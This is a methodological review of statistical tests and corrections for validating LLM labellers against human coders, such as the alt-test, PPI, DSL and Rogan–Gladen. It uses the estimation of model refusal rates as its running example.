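A precision threshold of 0.90 is the same for every task, however often human coders disagree. If two careful coders agree on only 80% of responses, a labeller as good as either of them would match a coder about 80% of the time and fall below the threshold. The main alternative is to accept a labeller if it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other.

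Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, made a simple version of this comparison. Three research assistants and three LLMs recoded messages from three published experiments, which the original studies had coded by hand. Average kappa was 0.750 between the LLMs and the assistants, and 0.682 between the assistants and the original coding. By this standard the LLMs did at least as well as people, even though 0.750 is below a threshold of 0.80.

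The standard may have been too easy to meet, because the original studies used different coding methods from the new assistants, which probably increased the human disagreement. On another measure, the LLMs differed from the assistants by 4.2% on average, while the two human codings differed by 2.8%. The paper accepts this gap because it isn't statistically significant, but small samples make any gap less likely to be significant. Several newer procedures instead fail the labeller unless the data show that it is not much worse than a person.

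### Leaving out one person at a time

The best known of these is the Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It has six steps:

1. At least three people and the labeller label the same responses.
2. Set one person aside, say coder A. For each response, find the share of the other coders who gave the same label as the labeller, and the share who gave the same label as A.
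3. Calculate how often the labeller's share is at least as high as A's, and how often A's is at least as high as the labeller's. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's rate. The labeller "wins" against A if its own rate is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for each coder, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of coders the labeller wins against. The labeller passes at 0.5 or above, so with three coders it must win against two.

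Suppose there are 100 responses. The labeller is closer to the other coders on 10, A is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the labeller's rate is 0.85 and A's is 0.90, and the difference has a standard error of 0.05. With ε at 0.2, the labeller has to beat 0.70. Its rate is three standard errors above that, so it wins even though A's rate is slightly higher. With ε at 0.1, it has to beat 0.80 and is only one standard error above, so it doesn't win.

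The allowance reflects the money and effort that an automated labeller saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the human coders are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. That makes sense for deciding whether to hire another coder, but less for deciding whether labels are good enough to publish, because a wrong label distorts a refusal rate by the same amount however much a human coder would have cost.

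The choice of ε can also determine whether an LLM passes. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every LLM passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. A team that picks ε after seeing the labels has as much freedom to influence the result as one that picks its precision threshold afterwards.

The experiments covered ten datasets and six LLMs that are now old. With simple prompts, at least one LLM passed on eight of the datasets, and better prompts raised this to nine. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every LLM passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. In most cases, an LLM that could pass did so with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.2, and with 100 to 150 when it was 0.1.

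Rare classes are a serious problem for the alt-test. In one dataset of summaries, people gave 89% of items the top score for consistency, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM would pass by giving every item that score. The same could happen with refusals. In the earlier example with 2% refusals and coders who are right 95% of the time, the coders agree with each other on 90.5% of responses. A program that labels everything "complied" would agree with each coder on about 93%, but it would find no refusals. A team studying a rare class should use the weighted version of the test, which gives each class equal influence.

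### Putting the labeller on the panel

Another approach is to replace a person with the labeller and see whether alpha changes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* describes an equivalence test that works like this:

1. Calculate alpha for a group of human coders.
2. Replace one coder's labels with the labeller's and recalculate alpha. Do this for each coder in turn.
3. Repeat both steps on many bootstrap samples, using the same resampled items for the human group and the mixed groups.
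4. Run two one-sided tests on the average alphas. One checks that the mixed groups' alpha isn't lower than the human group's by more than a set margin, and the other that it isn't higher by more than the margin. The labeller must pass both.

To set the margin, a second group of people labels the same items. The margin is the difference between the two groups' alphas, multiplied by a chosen fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* applied the test to GPT-4o mini on two existing datasets.

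| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the LLM | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Larger of the LLM's two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for the LLM | Pass | Fail |

The LLM failed on the political statements, even though alpha hardly changed, because the results varied too much between samples. Random labels lowered alpha there by only 0.008, well inside the margin, because one person in 43 has little influence on the group. Random labels also failed the test, but a large group makes it hard to tell a good labeller from a useless one. The pass on film ratings also means little because the human alphas are so low.

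The margin is unstable. If the two human groups have similar alphas, it is close to zero and even an excellent labeller will fail. If one group is careless, the margin is wide and the test is easier to pass. The p-value for film ratings also tended to fall as the study drew more bootstrap samples, even though these add no human labels, so a team should fix the number of bootstrap samples beforehand too.

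A labeller that is more accurate than the coders can fail an equivalence test by raising alpha too much. The AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues developed partly in response, sets no upper limit on the increase. It draws three human labels for each response, replaces one with the labeller's, and compares the mixed panel's alpha with the all-human panel's over many bootstrap samples. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), so the mixed panel's alpha may be up to 0.02 lower if the human alpha is 0.80, and up to 0.07 lower if it is 0.30.

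Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, and with the default prompts, 71 of 201 combinations passed. The dataset mattered more than the LLM. Every LLM tested on a set of restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on four other datasets, including one on which the human alpha was 0.90.

One set of images had known correct answers, which can be used to check whether the test accepts the right labellers. On average, people labelled 94% of these images correctly. Nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that a relative test can work, but it comes from a single task on which people rarely make mistakes.

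### How many people is a labeller worth?

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) replaces a pass or fail with a number called rater equivalence, which is how many people it takes for their combined labels to score as well as the classifier's. To find it, a team scores one person's labels against other people's, does the same with the combined labels of two people, then three, and so on, and compares these scores with the classifier's. Scores usually rise as the panel grows, because individual quirks cancel out. In one illustration the rater equivalence is 1.96, so the classifier does better than one person and slightly worse than two.

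The rule for combining the panel's labels must be good, because a poor rule lowers the human scores and makes the classifier look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues also advise scoring against one person at a time and averaging the scores, unless there is a single right answer and all errors are equally harmful. If 60% of people would call each response a refusal, a classifier that labels every response "refused" would agree with 60% of people, but it would score close to 100% against the majority vote of a large panel.

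How many human judges a labeller is equivalent to depends heavily on what the team measures. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other is not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half the judges chose the supposedly acceptable sentence, which suggests a bad label. Tang and Qu compared panels of one, three and five judges with LLMs, scoring both against the remaining judges.

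| Who checked the pairs | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority | Share of bad labels found | F1 for finding bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.869 | 0.47 | 0.239 |
| Three judges | 0.919 | 0.46 | 0.331 |
| Five judges | 0.934 | 0.44 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing a sentence | 0.953 | 0.09 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating each sentence | 0.901 | 0.39 | 0.254 |
| Three LLMs voting | 0.949 | 0.11 | 0.160 |

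Gemini's choices were worth more than five judges when measured by agreement, but less than one when measured by finding bad labels, which is the purpose of the check. An LLM that nearly always picks the intended answer will agree with most people, because most labels are right.

The preregistered result was less clear. Tang and Qu had predicted that even the best LLM's F1 would be below the three-judge panel's, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. The difference was −0.077, but the interval ran from −0.304 to +0.150 because there were only 19 bad labels. Under the rules set beforehand, this counted as a "weak pass". The result doesn't rule out that the best LLM is as good as three judges.

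The LLMs' mistakes also favoured the models that the test is meant to measure, a bias that a single agreement figure can't show. Among pairs whose labels people supported, ten language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the main LLM filter flagged than on those it accepted. In a Dutch dataset, the gap was 13.4 points. Deleting the flagged pairs would remove many questions that models get wrong and people get right.

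### Do people and models struggle with the same texts?

An automated labeller might agree with people as often as they agree with each other, but make its mistakes on texts that people find easy. Nakamura and colleagues therefore checked which texts the disagreements fell on, as well as how many there were. They set aside one of their three coders at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed.

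On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the LLMs matched the third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed and 66% when they differed. On the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The LLMs also disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts where the human coders disagreed as on texts where they agreed. Nakamura and colleagues call people and LLMs "observationally equivalent" because their rates of agreement are similar and the same texts are hard for both.

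Their workflow starts with people coding a small random sample to improve the codebook. The team then drops any LLM that agrees with people substantially less than they agree with each other, and has people review the texts on which the remaining LLMs disagree. This finds difficult cases without people having to review every text, but it misses texts on which every LLM makes the same mistake. The team should also decide in advance what number counts as "substantially" less.

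Nakamura and colleagues suggest publishing a range instead of forcing a label on texts that stay ambiguous. In the running example, the labeller marked 6,000 of 10,000 responses as refusals. Suppose 800 responses are ambiguous, including 500 of those 6,000. The refusal rate is 55% if none of the 800 counts as a refusal and 63% if all of them do. This range assumes that the labels on the clear responses are right.

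### Weak coders make the tests easier

All of these comparisons depend on how accurate the human labellers are. Suppose a labeller labels 85% of responses correctly, the two classes are equally common, and labellers make mistakes independently of one another.

| Each coder's accuracy | Alpha between coders | Coders agree with each other | Labeller agrees with a coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 90.5% | 81.5% |
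| 90% | 0.64 | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 67.5% |

The labeller is the same in every row, but it looks clearly worse than a person in the first row and better than a person in the last. Poor coders make a fixed precision threshold harder to meet and a relative test easier to pass. Although a labeller needs more responses to pass when labels are noisy, a team can supply them.

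A pass can therefore mean little when human coders often disagree with each other. The labeller in *Beyond Social Pressure* may be as good as a person, but the human coders there agreed so poorly that its labels can't support a precise estimate of how often models capitulate.

The developers of these tests recognise the problem. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report the agreement between coders and to use a smaller ε when that agreement is low. Omar and colleagues found that random labels could pass the AltRA-Test when the human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That minimum is still far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as the lowest acceptable value.

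A labeller can also pass by imitating a coder. Suppose two coders are each right 90% of the time, and the labeller reproduces the first coder's labels 90% of the time, with random slips. The labeller is then right only 82% of the time, so it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as either coder. But it agrees with the first coder on 90% of responses, while the second coder agrees with the first on only 82%, so the labeller would look better than the second coder.

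Baranski and colleagues make this argument with a more general model, so they also require that a study's conclusions be the same with either set of labels. In one of their experiments, people were more likely to reach the efficient outcome after a message containing a promise, whether human assistants or LLMs had identified the promises. This is a strong check, but it needs enough human labels to support the conclusion on their own. Most teams use an automated labeller because they don't have that many.

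Neither relative tests nor fixed thresholds can detect mistakes that people and the labeller share. Resnick and colleagues give the example of human labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would match 90% of them. A classifier that copied every human mistake and added as many of its own would also match 90%, but it would be right only 80% of the time.

### What a team with two coders can use

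| Method | With two coders | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of alphas | Works | The largest acceptable gap |
| Alternative Annotator Test | Possible but unreliable | ε and the winning rate |
| Equivalence test on alpha | Only if the team sets the margin itself, since the published method needs at least four people | The margin, or the fraction used to calculate it, and the number of bootstrap samples |
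| AltRA-Test | Doesn't work | The share of extra disagreement allowed |
| Rater equivalence | Can show only whether the labeller is worth one person | The measure and the rule for combining labels |
| "Observational Equivalence" workflow | Works with several LLMs | When to drop an LLM and what counts as ambiguous |

Calderon and colleagues allow the alt-test with two coders but consider it less reliable, because there is no consensus to compare with. The pass mark, a winning rate of 0.5, is also too low for two coders, because a labeller can reach it by beating only one of them, which it can do by imitating the other. This is a real risk if one coder wrote the labeller's instructions, as in *The As-If Machine*. A team that uses the test with two coders should require the labeller to beat both.

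The direct comparison is simpler. The team uses the same responses to calculate alpha between the coders and between the labeller and each coder. It then subtracts the coders' alpha from the labeller's average alpha and bootstraps an interval for the difference. The team accepts the labeller if the lower end of the interval is above the negative of the margin.

This requires a fairly large sample. Suppose the team codes 200 responses split evenly between two classes, and the labeller is exactly as good as the coders, with every pair agreeing 90% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap would be the estimate plus or minus about 0.08. The labeller would pass about three-quarters of the time with a margin of 0.10, but only about a quarter of the time with a margin of 0.05.

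Relative tests still depend on an arbitrary number, the margin, but they adjust to the difficulty of the task, which a fixed threshold can't do. They work best alongside a minimum alpha for the coders, so that a labeller can't pass because the coders were careless. The team should also make the comparison for each class. For example, comparing how often coder B confirms coder A's "refused" labels with how often B confirms the labeller's would expose a labeller that never finds a refusal.

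## How do the remaining label errors change an evaluation's results?

An automated labeller can meet its precision threshold and still give the wrong refusal rate. Suppose it labels 120 of 1,000 responses as refusals with a precision of 0.90, and 3% of the other 880 are refusals that it missed. Then 108 of the 120 are real refusals, and about 26 of the 880 are too. The team would report a refusal rate of 12%, while the true rate is 13.4%.

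The labeller's recall here is 108/134.4, or 0.804, and the two rates are related in a simple way:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

The reported rate is right whenever precision equals recall, because the number of false labels then equals the number of misses. A labeller with 0.60 for both would give the right rate, even though two in five of its "refused" labels were wrong. The labeller in the example has much better precision, but its reported rate is about a tenth too low.

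### Two equal models that look different

Comparisons between models can be misleading even if precision is perfect. Suppose two models each refuse 20% of 2,000 requests. The labeller's recall is 0.95 for the first model, which refuses with a stock phrase, and 0.70 for the second, which often changes the subject instead. The measured refusal rates are then 19% and 14%.

The usual 95% interval for that gap runs from 2.7 to 7.3 points, so the difference looks well established. Collecting more responses would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The team would need to estimate recall for each model separately to discover the problem.

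### Correcting a rate with sensitivity and specificity

If a team knows how often the labeller makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards to the true rate. Sensitivity (Se) is another name for recall. Specificity (Sp) is the share of responses outside the class that the labeller correctly leaves out. If the true rate is θ, the share of responses that the labeller puts in the class, p, combines the real cases it finds with its false alarms:

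p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the first example, 853.6 of the 865.6 responses that weren't refusals were correctly not labelled as refusals, so specificity is 0.986. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.986 − 1) / (0.804 + 0.986 − 1), or 13.4%. In the second example specificity is 1, so the formula divides the measured rate by recall, and 19%/0.95 and 14%/0.70 both give 20%.

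The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that labels at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. The formula can also make a comparison between models less accurate if a team uses the same error rates for every model. In the second example, using the average recall of 0.825 for both models would give corrected rates of 23% and 17%, widening the false gap from five points to six.

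Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger effect in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and the LLM Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. The true difference was known from the answer key. This table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

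| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

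In biology, the shared correction more than doubled the error, yet the result looked conclusive. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma. A stronger judge should do better, but the shared correction was also misleading in maths, where J was 0.40 and 0.52. The interval for the difference between those values included zero, yet the correction produced an apparently conclusive gap between two nearly equal models. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates between models.

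### Prediction-powered inference

The last row of the table uses a different method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, it measures the labeller's average error on the human-coded sample and subtracts it:

corrected rate = automated rate in the full data − (automated rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

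In the running example, the labeller marked 60% of the 10,000 responses as refused. In the random sample of 200, it marked 120 as refused and the coders marked 113. The labeller therefore overcounted refusals by 7/200, or 3.5 points, and subtracting this from 60% gives a corrected rate of 56.5%.

The interval has to allow for uncertainty in that average error. The labeller wrongly marked 12 of the 200 as refused and missed 5 real refusals, so its error was +1 or −1 on 17 responses and 0 on the rest. The variance of these errors is 17/200 − 0.035², or 0.084. Adding the much smaller uncertainty from the 9,800 responses that nobody coded gives the standard error:

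√(0.60 × 0.40 / 9,800 + 0.084 / 200) = 0.021

The corrected rate is therefore 56.5%, plus or minus 4.1 points. The next table compares this estimate with those from the other ways of using the same data, assuming the responses are independent.

| Method | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated labels alone | 60.0% | 59.0%–61.0% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 56.5% | 49.6%–63.4% |
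| Rogan–Gladen | 56.5% | 51.7%–61.3% |
| PPI | 56.5% | 52.4%–60.6% |

The last three estimates are identical only because the invented sample has the same mix of automated labels as the full data. The announced 60% is just inside the PPI interval, so the 200 human labels don't rule it out, but they do show that an interval of 59% to 61% was far too narrow. Without the automated labels, the team would have needed about 550 human labels to match PPI's precision with 200.

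PPI's interval is also narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this always holds in large samples if the human-coded responses are chosen at random from the data. Rogan–Gladen can even do worse than using the human labels alone. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a condition for it to do better with the same number of human labels. If the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

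A tuned version of PPI multiplies both automated rates by a number, λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the labeller is biased. A good choice of λ narrows the interval. In the running example, the best value is about 0.82, which reduces the margin from 4.1 points to 3.9.

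With very few human labels, tuned PPI can do worse than the human labels alone, because the team has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that tuned PPI does better only if the automated and human labels correlate strongly enough. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Refusal labels aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the correlation in the running example is 0.83, far above both.

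### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, handles samples in which some responses were more likely to be coded than others. It gives each response a corrected value called a pseudo-outcome. For a response that nobody coded, this is the predicted label. For a coded response it is:

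pseudo-outcome = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being coded

In the earlier example of weighted precision, the coders read 50 of model A's 900 "refused" responses and 50 of model B's 100, so the chance of being coded was 1/18 for model A and 1/2 for model B. If the prediction is the automated label, every "refused" response starts with a value of 1 and keeps it if the coders confirm the label. If they reject the label, the value becomes 1 + 18 × (0 − 1) = −17 for model A and 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1 for model B.

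The coders rejected 2 responses from model A and 20 from model B, so the pseudo-outcomes add up to 1,000 − 2 × 18 − 20 × 2, or 924, which matches the weighted precision of 0.924. A value of −17 makes no sense as a label for a single response, but the values are right on average, so a team can use them in a regression, for instance to test whether refusals depend on the language of the prompt. To estimate the full refusal rate, the coders would also have to read some responses that the labeller hadn't marked as "refused".

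In the full method, a statistical model predicts the human label from the automated label and other information about the response. The team splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so a response's human label never influences the prediction for that response. Better predictions narrow the interval, but even bad ones don't bias the result in large samples.

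Egami and colleagues tried this on existing datasets with 100 human labels each. In a misinformation dataset, the LLM labelled 77.6% of texts correctly. The uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points on average, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With DSL, the bias disappeared and the interval contained the true value 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points with DSL and 5.0 with the human labels alone. In a toxicity dataset, where the LLM labelled only 56.6% of texts correctly, the typical error was 4.9 points with DSL and 5.0 with the human labels alone, so adding the automated labels barely reduced the error.

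### What the sample must satisfy

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The labeller has the same sensitivity and specificity on the coded responses as on the full data |
| PPI, in the simple form above | The labeller has the same average error on both, which a simple random sample ensures apart from chance |
| DSL | Every response had a known chance of being coded, and none had a chance of zero |

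A team that codes only responses labelled "refused" breaks all three assumptions.

An advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the human labels can come from data with a different true rate. Suppose a team uses the labeller from the first example on a new model that refuses half of all requests, and the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It would mark 40.9% of responses as refusals. If the team reused the old precision of 0.90 and the old 3% of misses, it would estimate a true rate of 38.6%, because both figures depend on how common refusals are. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 50%, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. But Fiedler's results show that it can fail badly if the error rates differ between models, and a team can't know whether they do without coding some of the new model's responses. Once it has coded a random sample of those, it might as well use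 PPI or DSL.

### How often do uncorrected labels change a conclusion?

Researchers have known about this problem for decades but rarely act on it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that had used trained classifiers to label text. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that the classifier mislabelled texts in a way that might introduce error, and only one study corrected for it.

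The same paper gives an example with 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, agreed with human labels on 92% of them. An analysis using Perspective's labels found that the number of likes had a small negative effect on toxicity, but an analysis using the human labels detected no effect. Perspective was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, and errors that follow such a pattern can bias a result in either direction. In one simulation, a classifier with 74% accuracy reversed the sign of an effect. This contradicts the common belief that labelling errors only make real effects look smaller.

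Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on a larger scale by having 18 LLMs redo 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the LLM's labels with the one from human labels. The best LLMs led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small ones about half the time. When the p-value was close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70%.

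The 31% shouldn't be read as the chance that a current AI evaluation is wrong, because the study used GPT-4o and other LLMs of its time or earlier. It also counted a change from a p-value of 0.04 to one of 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, and about half of its hypotheses came from splitting texts by keywords, not from the original data. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a researcher could have deliberately produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, by choosing among the LLMs and a few rewordings of the instructions. A team should therefore fix the labeller and its instructions in advance, along with the thresholds.

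Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between agreement among human annotators and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is weak evidence, because the study had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. As a result, alpha was either exactly 1 or unknown for most tasks.

### Does correction make thresholds unnecessary?

PPI and DSL don't require an accurate labeller. If precision is poor, the corrected interval is wide, which shows readers how little the evaluation established. TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that even classifiers below the usual accuracy standards can be useful with correction. A pass mark for precision seems crude by comparison, since the 12% in the first example passes and a labeller whose errors are easy to correct might fail.

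This argument is largely right for rates and comparisons. A team that plans to correct its results could replace the precision threshold with a maximum width for the corrected interval, also fixed before coding. But wide intervals make real effects harder to detect. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction methods brought false positives down to the intended level but made the analysis miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. Correction also repairs only totals and averages, so precision still matters if a team publishes the labels themselves, quotes individual responses as examples of refusals or uses the labels to train another model.

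Correction also makes the human labels more important, because all of these methods rely on them being correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the result when they aren't, which has the same form as the one for the automated labeller but uses the coders' error rates. In the earlier example of rare refusals, 2% of responses were refusals and each coder was right 95% of the time. Such a coder would label 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.8%, of responses as refusals. A correction based on one coder's labels would therefore converge to 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and coding more responses would only narrow the interval around that figure.

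A team that knew the coders' error rates very accurately could apply the Rogan–Gladen formula again and recover the 2%. If it thought that coders wrongly called 4% of other responses refusals, when the real figure was 5%, it would get 3.1% instead. The corrected share in *Frontier Lag* also depended on whose labels the study used. A threshold for alpha is therefore useful even for a team that corrects its results.

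Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a way to correct the coders' labels as well as the automated ones. Two coders label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those to correct the automated labels. In their experiments, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the adjudicated labels alone, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information.

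The expert must also review some responses on which the coders agree, because adjudicating only the disagreements leaves the coders' shared mistakes uncorrected. Each agreement can have a lower chance of being selected for review than a disagreement, but the chance can't be zero. For a team with two coders, sending the expert even 20 or 30 randomly chosen agreements would at least show whether shared mistakes are common.

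Other researchers want to rely less on human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements, which requires assumptions about how their errors are related. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, argues that tiredness, inattention and subjectivity make human labels a questionable standard for correcting an LLM. Hansen proposes having an LLM write new texts from the label it assigned and checking whether they resemble the original. Two further tests check whether the LLM can recover a label from a text it wrote for that label, and whether different labels lead to clearly different texts.

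Hansen acknowledges that a labeller could pass the check if its labelling and its writing were wrong in exactly opposite ways, but considers this highly unlikely. It may be more likely when the same LLM does both and misunderstands a class in the same way each time. The check could still be a useful addition to human coding, particularly for finding labels that capture little of what a text is about.

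### When people and labeller agree on the wrong thing

Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the adjudication procedure would assign. They point out that this label matches the concept a study wants to measure only if the procedure captures that concept. No correction can test whether it does, because the corrected estimate still reflects whatever the adjudicator's rules define.

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of the quality of classroom teaching, on which even experts agreed very little. One family of trained models looked "super-human" by the usual measures, but methods that allowed for the unreliable labels showed that the models relied partly on spurious correlations and that both the models and the human raters had racial biases. A model that reproduces the raters' bias will match their labels more closely than a fair model would, so it scores higher when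 those labels are the standard. The same methods also identified tasks on which the models could cut human costs by 80% while reducing bias.

A more direct test of validity is to change a text in a way that should change its label. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven LLM judges this way on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style and should have left the verdict the same. Others should have changed the verdict because they made the claim broader, or made it sound more certain, than the evidence allowed. Human annotators decided the direction in which each claim had changed.

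The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time after style edits, but changed it only 31.9% of the time after edits that changed the meaning. They were therefore consistent, but often missed what they were supposed to measure. All seven were better at detecting an increase in a claim's scope than an increase in its certainty. Overclaiming is subtle, and judges would probably do better on refusals.

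In the same study, simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets for testing judges. In one of these datasets, MT-Bench, the predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes. Each label was a choice between two answers, so guessing would match about half of them. A judge that favored the same surface features would agree with people more often without assessing the quality of the answers.

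To run a small version of the edit test, a team that studies refusals could take 50 clear refusals and make two copies of each, one with the apology reworded and one with the forbidden instructions added at the end. If the codebook defines a refusal by what the response delivers, the label should stay the same for the first copy and change for the second. Coders should also label the edited responses, mixed in with ordinary ones. If the coders and the automated labeller both still call the second copy a refusal, they may agree closely on the main sample, but the refusal rate includes responses that gave users what they asked for.
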